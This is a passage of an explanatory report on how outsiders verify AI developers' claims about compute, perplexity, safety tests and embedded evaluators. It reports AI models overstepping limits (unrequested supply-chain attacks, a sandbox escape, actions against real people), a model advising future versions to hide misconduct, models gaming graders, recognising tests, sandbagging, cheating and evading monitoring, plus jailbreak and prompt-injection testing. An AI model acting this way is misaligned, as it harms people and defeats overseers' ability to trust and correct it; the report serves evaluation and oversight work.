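For a closed model, the number of chips and the length of the run are often guesses too. If the figures for chips, time and speed could each be off by a factor of two, the result could be up to eight times too high or too low, though a factor of about three is more typical if the errors are independent. That is accurate enough to distinguish a run on the scale of V3 from one a hundred times larger, but not to tell which of two similar companies used more computing power.

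Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to training compute, because some developers get much more out of the same computing power than others. V3 and Llama 3.1 405B performed about equally well, but an outsider who assumed they had needed the same number of GPU-hours would have overestimated V3's by a factor of 11. Converting operations into a cost requires further guesses about chip prices, failed experiments and salaries.

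### How much of its own research does Claude lead?

Claims about a company's internal use of AI are even harder to check, because outsiders can't see the work and the company chooses how to measure it. In September 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, a figure based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The percentage depends on what counts as leading and on how Anthropic divides research into pieces. Counting tasks would give a different result from counting working hours if Claude led many small tasks and people led the few large ones. Ratings by Claude models could also share a bias, such as giving too much credit to work that resembles their own. Outside researchers could test for this by rating a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings, but they would need access to confidential work.

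Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic's research has become. If Claude took over all the work that would otherwise have filled 26% of people's time, the same research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's share could also rise without speeding up existing research, if it mostly led projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

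### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives internal figures for how well the company's base models predict text. A base model is a model after pre-training, before the developer tunes it to hold conversations or reason at length. AI companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

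To measure perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one token at a time and records the probability p the model gave to each token that came next. The log-perplexity L is the average of −ln p over the tokens, and the perplexity is e^L. Lower values mean better predictions. L is the same kind of quantity as the loss OpenAI said it had predicted for GPT-4.

OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. The table's last column converts each value into the probability the model typically gave to the correct token (e^−L, a geometric average).

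| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that new abilities have tended to appear as perplexity fell, and he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on it. Progress sped up steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. He says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. The published values can't confirm this account, because perplexity would fall in the same way whether people or AI systems came up with the ideas.

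Perplexity also doesn't reflect much of what makes recent models better. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, and OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

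Comparing L across companies is difficult because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average L of 0.9, and another into 800 tokens with an average of 1.0. The second model has a worse average but a better total, 800 against 900. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, which would remove this problem. OpenAI's own series may have the same problem, since GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that the published values don't correct for this.

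Microsoft has gone furthest towards an outside comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it ran MAI-2 Base on the same test, split the text the same way, and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A second company can therefore use the test, but Microsoft was measuring its own model, so its score is also self-reported and doesn't confirm OpenAI's. Thezvi wants Anthropic to publish its scores too, but suggests that securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

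Outsiders can measure the perplexity of an open-weight base model without anyone's permission. V3's base model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a tester can run it on private text and compare its perplexity per byte with that of other open-weight models. To include OpenAI's models, the tester would need the models themselves or the code that OpenAI tests them on. Suleyman describes Microsoft's access to that code as a special case.

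## How are safety claims checked for open-weight and for closed models?

A developer that calls its model safe may mean that the model isn't capable of serious harm, that its safeguards stop people from misusing it, or that it doesn't take harmful actions nobody asked for. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a weak model may be harmless even without safeguards, and a model that refuses every malicious request may still break into a computer its user told it to leave alone.

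Testers need different conditions to check different safety claims. They want a model's filters off when they measure what it can do, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. When they test safeguards, they need the same filters that customers get. They check whether a model respects its limits by giving it a legitimate task and watching whether it oversteps. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters. Only the developer can switch off a closed model's filters, so it decides who can measure the model's full abilities.

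### GLM-5.2: testing what Z.ai hadn't reported

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding results but none for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI tested all three on its own servers. It used the 8-bit version of the model, Z.ai's recommended settings and, for mathematics, Z.ai's own prompt. CAISI had checked the 8-bit version by reproducing science and mathematics scores, which doesn't show whether rounding the weights changes how often the model refuses requests.

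The table shows CAISI's hacking results, in percent. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CAISI tested the American models without their developers' filters, though the refusals trained into the models remained. GLM-5.2 was clearly the weakest of the four.

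GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it work against its user. CAISI put each model in a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. Because this second test covered only one attack goal and one method of entry, CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

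CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. CAISI wrote 30 requests for cyberattack help, each with a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around refusals). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI graded these answers for detail, not accuracy, so some detailed answers may have been wrong.

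In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters the public gets and GLM-5.2 with no filters, as someone who downloaded it would. This is a fair comparison of what users can get from each model, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the filters.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, and none of its biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. This result is starker than CAISI's, but the two are compatible if SaferAI's tasks were more like ExploitBench than like CAISI's openly malicious requests.

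SaferAI also tried Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. The refusals are good evidence that Claude's safeguards work, but they kept SaferAI from measuring what the model can do. CAISI could measure the newer Opus 4.8 because CAISI had a version without the filters. Someone planning an attack may get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger model that refuses. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos says that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

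### Kimi K3: a test before the weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. They didn't say how they accessed the model. The most likely route is Moonshot's API, which was already open to customers, and the institutes wrote that K3's "hosting setup" limited them to a selection of tests. If they used the API, the results apply to the version on Moonshot's servers, which might differ from the weights it later released.

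The assessment gives rounded ExploitBench scores, so the table uses the more exact scores from The Decoder's report. The simulated attack is the 32-step attack on a corporate network that UK AISI also used to measure how far open-weight models lag.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
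| Step reached in the simulated attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Two American models had done so in six and seven of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. But one success shows that K3 can complete the simulated attack, and an attacker can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

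A real network would be harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its designers left open. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way into the network. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

The American models' average of 76.2% is hard to interpret because the institutes didn't name the models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The best ExploitBench score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment was Mythos Preview's 57.2%, so either the unnamed group included a stronger model or the institutes changed the settings. The institutes also tested the American models without filters, so the gap between 32.2% and 76.2% measures ability rather than how much help an ordinary user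 would get from each model.

The institutes haven't explained why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24.4% in the joint one. CAISI gave the first score a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second was equally precise, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. Both assessments used the same weights and the same 41 flaws, so a change in the harness or in the limits on each attempt is a more likely cause. CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in its own testing software and allowed 300 messages per task, but the joint assessment doesn't list its equivalent settings.

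The joint assessment appeared unusually fast, a week after K3's launch. A former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy writes in Just Security that CAISI also tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because leaders at the Commerce Department couldn't decide what to do. A government can test a model with public weights without the developer's permission, but it doesn't have to share what it finds.

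### Do safeguards count if users can remove them?

Critics of open-weight releases argue that good safeguard results for a downloadable model mean little because users can remove the safeguards. UK AISI explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve its filters or withdraw the model. These measures depend on controlling access, so they don't work on copies that other people run. Every copy includes the refusals trained into the weights, but users can often undo that training easily.

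CAISI accepts this point. It tested GLM-5.2 only by prompting it, and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. A model that helps to build attacks as released will also help after someone has tampered with it, so the bad results apply to altered versions too. GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious requests are much weaker evidence, because they apply only to people who leave the model as it is.

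The objection is weaker for hijacking, because a company that uses GLM-5.2 to handle its email has no reason to remove the model's resistance to hidden instructions. CAISI's hijacking results therefore remain useful to that company.

Safeguards on closed models also fail. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. But the developer of a closed model can fix a known weakness for every user, which Z.ai can't do for downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

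Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, answers critics that open-weight models also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Papadatos thinks this benefit is overstated because criminals can change tactics within a week but a hospital can't. They disagree about whether companies should release such models, but neither argument makes removable safeguards more reliable. Testers have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, so the most important safety question about an open-weight model is what it can do without them.

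In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from two stages of training for the open-weight version. Moonshot then ran both versions on its own test, which uses newly discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software.

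| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, full version | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight version | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The full version solved 57 percentage points more of the tasks than K3, and the open-weight version kept about five-sixths of that gain. Moonshot said it aimed to keep open-weight models from extending what people can do in offensive hacking. By its own figures it met that aim, because DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher.

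In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the account unusually frank for a launch announcement but notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the weights came out. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can measure the open-weight version's hacking ability with tests such as ExploitBench. They would need Moonshot's private test to check the 81.0%, and would also need the full version to confirm how much ability Moonshot removed.

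Users might also be able to train the missing skills back in. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, but that the effect didn't necessarily survive further training. Protein models are very different from Kimi, so the finding may not carry over, but outsiders with K3.1 Pro's weights can test this directly. Anthropic took a similar approach with a closed model, Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the company avoided training it on hacking tasks. Anthropic has less reason to worry about the skills being restored, because users don't have the weights.

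A week after K3's launch, Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* argued that Chinese open-weight models didn't yet seem capable enough to do much damage. Three months later, in Moonshot's own test, its next open-weight model solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3. UK AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. A reassuring capability result for one open-weight model can therefore go out of date with the next release.

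### Does the developer have a rule to break?

Test results can show that a model is dangerous, but outsiders can't tell whether releasing it broke the developer's own rules unless the developer published those rules beforehand. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework. The Next Web reports that Z.ai released none with GLM-5.2 and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions. CAISI's findings therefore can't show that Z.ai broke a published safety commitment.

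Chinese rules don't obviously fill the gap. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

Moonshot's aim for K3.1 Pro is closer to a rule, and the company measured the model and acted before releasing it. But outsiders would struggle to hold Moonshot to that aim, because it hasn't named a score at which it would keep a model's weights private. If the standard is that a new model shouldn't add to what people can already download, the limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger open-weight model. Moonshot also plans to gradually expand its open-weight models' abilities in this area.

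### What outsiders examined in Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's framework names thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In a system card, the company reports where it thinks a model falls. The table lists four conclusions from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and the evidence the card's summary gives for each.

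| Conclusion | Evidence in the summary |
|---|---|
| The model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 | Anthropic's own tests and a comparison with its earlier Mythos 5.1 |
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Internal measures and outside tests |
| It shows no sign of being able to develop new kinds of cyberattack | Anthropic's own tests |
| The risk of catastrophe from the model pursuing aims of its own is low | Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 |

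METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested the second of these conclusions. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a public AI research contest. Anthropic writes that the outside testing agreed with its own conclusion.

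METR's work covers only part of the claim. Anthropic says in its summary that AI hadn't doubled the speed of its research for a sustained period. METR based its assessment mainly on how well the model did on long, difficult tasks, which is evidence of how much it could help. Measuring how much faster Anthropic's research had actually become requires the company's internal records. METR also says that it didn't check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies or assess whether the model's aims and behaviour were safe.

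METR had some independence because Anthropic didn't pay for the work and METR wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names a second outside tester, Frontier Design, and says "external evaluators" tested the model before release. Readers could easily take that to mean that outsiders had checked the model's safety in general, but METR had looked at only one subject.

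Readers have to trust Anthropic more on weapons and hacking, because the summary cites the company's own tests in these areas. Anthropic sells another model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two explains that anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and hacking. A test of Fable can show that its safeguards work, but it may greatly underestimate the abilities the two forms share.

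Self-reported results are more believable when they make the company look bad. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds in its products, and reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison, a result the company would have little reason to invent. But the company still chooses which tests to run. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complains that recent Claude models do so well on Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests can no longer distinguish between them, and that Anthropic now relies on "vibes". In *GPT 5.5*, he calls OpenAI's system card for that model thin and doubts that its tests would have caught a new problem. He wants every company to run all the tests that any of them runs, which would at least make their results comparable.

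### Does the model stay within its limits?

Governments have helped fill some gaps in company testing because developers give them access that customers don't have. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release with the filters for hacking switched off. UK AISI ran simulations to see whether the model would attack targets outside its task using supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the victim relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs without being asked. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

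OpenAI's own test pointed in the opposite direction, with Sol overstepping in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both results can be accurate because the two tests used different scenarios. A reader with only OpenAI's figures would conclude that Astra was much better than Sol at respecting its limits, but UK AISI's result is a strong reason to doubt that this holds generally.

UK AISI needed the filters off for this test because they might have blocked the attack before it was complete, and UK AISI would then have learned about the filters instead of the model. Because the filters were off, the 29.2% figure shows what could happen if they failed or if OpenAI ran the model internally without them. It doesn't estimate how often customers will see such attacks.

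UK AISI also discovered serious misconduct by accident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations that their instructions hadn't authorised. UK AISI published a report on the incident and later a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's tests before those incidents had supported the lower rating.

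Outsiders can study such behaviour in open-weight models without an invitation. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that Frontier Security, an American company, found that Kimi K3 could get out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) created by UK AISI. K3 didn't go on to attack anyone else's website. The result is evidence that K3 ignores its limits if Frontier Security had told it to stay inside, but only evidence of ability if the company had challenged it to escape. Other researchers can settle this by running the released weights with both sets of instructions.

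### When a model recognises a test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently. UK AISI showed in April 2026 that an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw could work out where it was running, despite precautions to hide this. From inside a sandbox, the agent identified UK AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

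A simple calculation shows how recognition can distort a result. Suppose a model recognises a share d of tests. It oversteps its limits at a rate t when it recognises a test and at a rate b otherwise, including in real use. The rate that testers measure is

m = d × t + (1 − d) × b.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests and oversteps in 10% of real tasks, it will overstep in only 1% of tests. Running more tests doesn't solve the problem. If testers see no misconduct in 300 runs, they can be 95% confident that the rate in their tests is below about 1%. But if the model recognised 90% of those tests, the rate in real use could still be as high as 10%.

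A model that recognises a simulation could also look more dangerous than it is, because it might attack a target only because no real person would suffer. If Astra recognised UK AISI's simulations, the 29.2% could be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without knowing how Astra behaves when it thinks the targets are real.

Tests of ability have the same weakness, because a model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform. Cheating can also raise scores, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

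Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by making the test more realistic. Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests of Opus 5.5, and acknowledges that its testing "still has limits". Researchers with access to the weights can also look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. Anyone with enough hardware can try this on Kimi K3, but only Anthropic and people it gives access to can try it on Claude. UK AISI says some of its work on understanding models depends on open weights.

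## What do evaluators working inside closed companies get to see and say?

Outsiders can study how Anthropic and OpenAI train their closed models, and how staff use them, only if the companies let them in. Both companies announced formal programmes for this in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The embedded evaluators belong to outside organisations but work on the company's premises with some of its internal systems. They can read records that customers never see, but the company chooses which ones and can have some of what they learn removed from their public reports.

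### Why a finished model isn't enough

Companies have mostly brought in outside testers near the end of a model's development. OpenAI had outside groups test whether GPT-5 could work alone on long tasks, deceive people, help plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that such testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their conclusions less reliable.

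Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against the people who control them, argues that outsiders should start testing long before launch. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that a tester who arrives just before launch can't watch bad behaviour develop during training or see what the model does inside the company, where staff may already be using it.

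OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider who only questioned the finished model could easily miss this, because the evidence is in the training records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning. As that training went on, models could increasingly put their graders' preferences ahead of the user's instructions. Such a model may do well on a final test because it has learned what graders like.

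Training data can also change what a good test result means. TecnoAndroid cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who gives the example of a test of whether a model resists shutdown. Without the training data, an outsider can't tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

These are good reasons to want earlier access, but they don't prove that embedded evaluators would catch what a company misses. OpenAI itself published the finding about Sol. Many researchers, including Apollo's, believe that permanent observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but nobody can test that now.

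### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before METR staff began working inside the company. These reports set out Anthropic's case for how much danger its models pose. In its first review, in 2025, METR listed the kinds of evidence Anthropic relied on, including capability tests, the observed behaviour of released models, and trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Most of that evidence was already in the public report, so METR's main contribution was an expert second opinion.

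Anthropic later shared more for its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, giving METR (2026) an unredacted copy and other materials. METR reviewed both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. Readers of that version can see that a passage is missing, but they need someone who has read it to tell them whether it matters.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic report on the risk from AI automating research and development didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer surveys of this kind accurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked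 the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research.

METR criticised the argument, but the conclusion could still have been right. Even so, the review is good evidence that METR will publish findings its partners don't like. But the review didn't cover a stronger model that Anthropic already had when it was published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the claims cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so don't apply to Mythos Preview, which had appeared in April.

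METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, with access to the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers couldn't see the redacted passages, but they had an outside evaluator's judgment of whether those passages mattered.

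### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company didn't publish more because some of the relevant information could help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

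Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The last exclusion could matter for safety because a new design that did more of its reasoning in numbers instead of readable text, for example, would be harder to monitor.

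Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Readers would then know about the disagreement but couldn't judge who was right. The prospect of a public dispute gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

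1. Evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
3. Evaluators have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. For now, a SecureBio review that Anthropic approved is weaker evidence than a METR report, because readers can't know what Anthropic would have refused to approve.

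### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will assess four claims:

- training didn't give models an incentive to subvert controls;
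- demanding tests don't provoke them to do it;
- models haven't tried it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI will provide relevant code, training data and records of reinforcement learning, and let Apollo query models from intermediate stages of training. It can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. According to UA.News, OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because the data might reflect badly on the company.

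Apollo may speak only with employees OpenAI approves, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo has independent evidence for it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo had no logs, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. The rule reduces the risk of publishing a mistaken remark, but it also lets OpenAI withhold true information that only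 its staff can supply.

METR's first assignment is to look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample relevant checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts at tasks. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

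Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. It gets raw reasoning from a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends.

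Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions OpenAI requests, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public has the least other evidence about those models. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the staff who ran the original tests will see the results.

Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. It will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but its main purpose isn't to check claims for the public.

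| Evaluator and company | Access | Choice of questions | Publication | Pay and possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff; systems like those of the company's risk teams | Can report on risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Takes no pay; accepts model access and tokens |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; approved employees only | Four agreed claims about subversion | Two reports; redactions, whose effect Apollo can explain | Has done joint research with OpenAI |
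| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from one large training run | METR sets priorities within that run | Not part of the terms Mowshowitz quotes | Takes no pay; accepts model access and tokens |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved staff for six weeks; a handful of models | Quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Takes no pay; OpenAI covers computing costs |
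| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Monitoring and debugging | Mainly internal, with some public findings | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion |

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators. He promised them "employee-like access". Many safety researchers say the November programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have narrow assignments and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

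Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves many of the evaluators, chooses whom some of them can speak to and gives each organisation different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the objection rests on published terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than one METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

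Transluce, one of the organisations OpenAI chose, writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is the best evidence of what evaluators get to see, because Transluce had little reason to understate the access it had just negotiated.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These statements don't show that the evaluators have an employee's access, even if they are all true. OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise, but could still do so in a later phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, but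 they haven't settled the details.

Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, though he welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. He thinks it may satisfy the voluntary White House Accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement, but not the stronger pledge Altman had made.

### Who decides what the public reads?

Earlier in October, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. Another said the dispute was hard to settle because the information a company most wants to protect can also show how risky a model is. For example, details of how a company trained a model may help a competitor copy it and also explain why it misbehaves.

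Companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods, which can limit when an evaluator moves to another company, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed protections for evaluators. Developers would let them interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access.

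In an earlier pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked with an escort, on devices that never left the premises.

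The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

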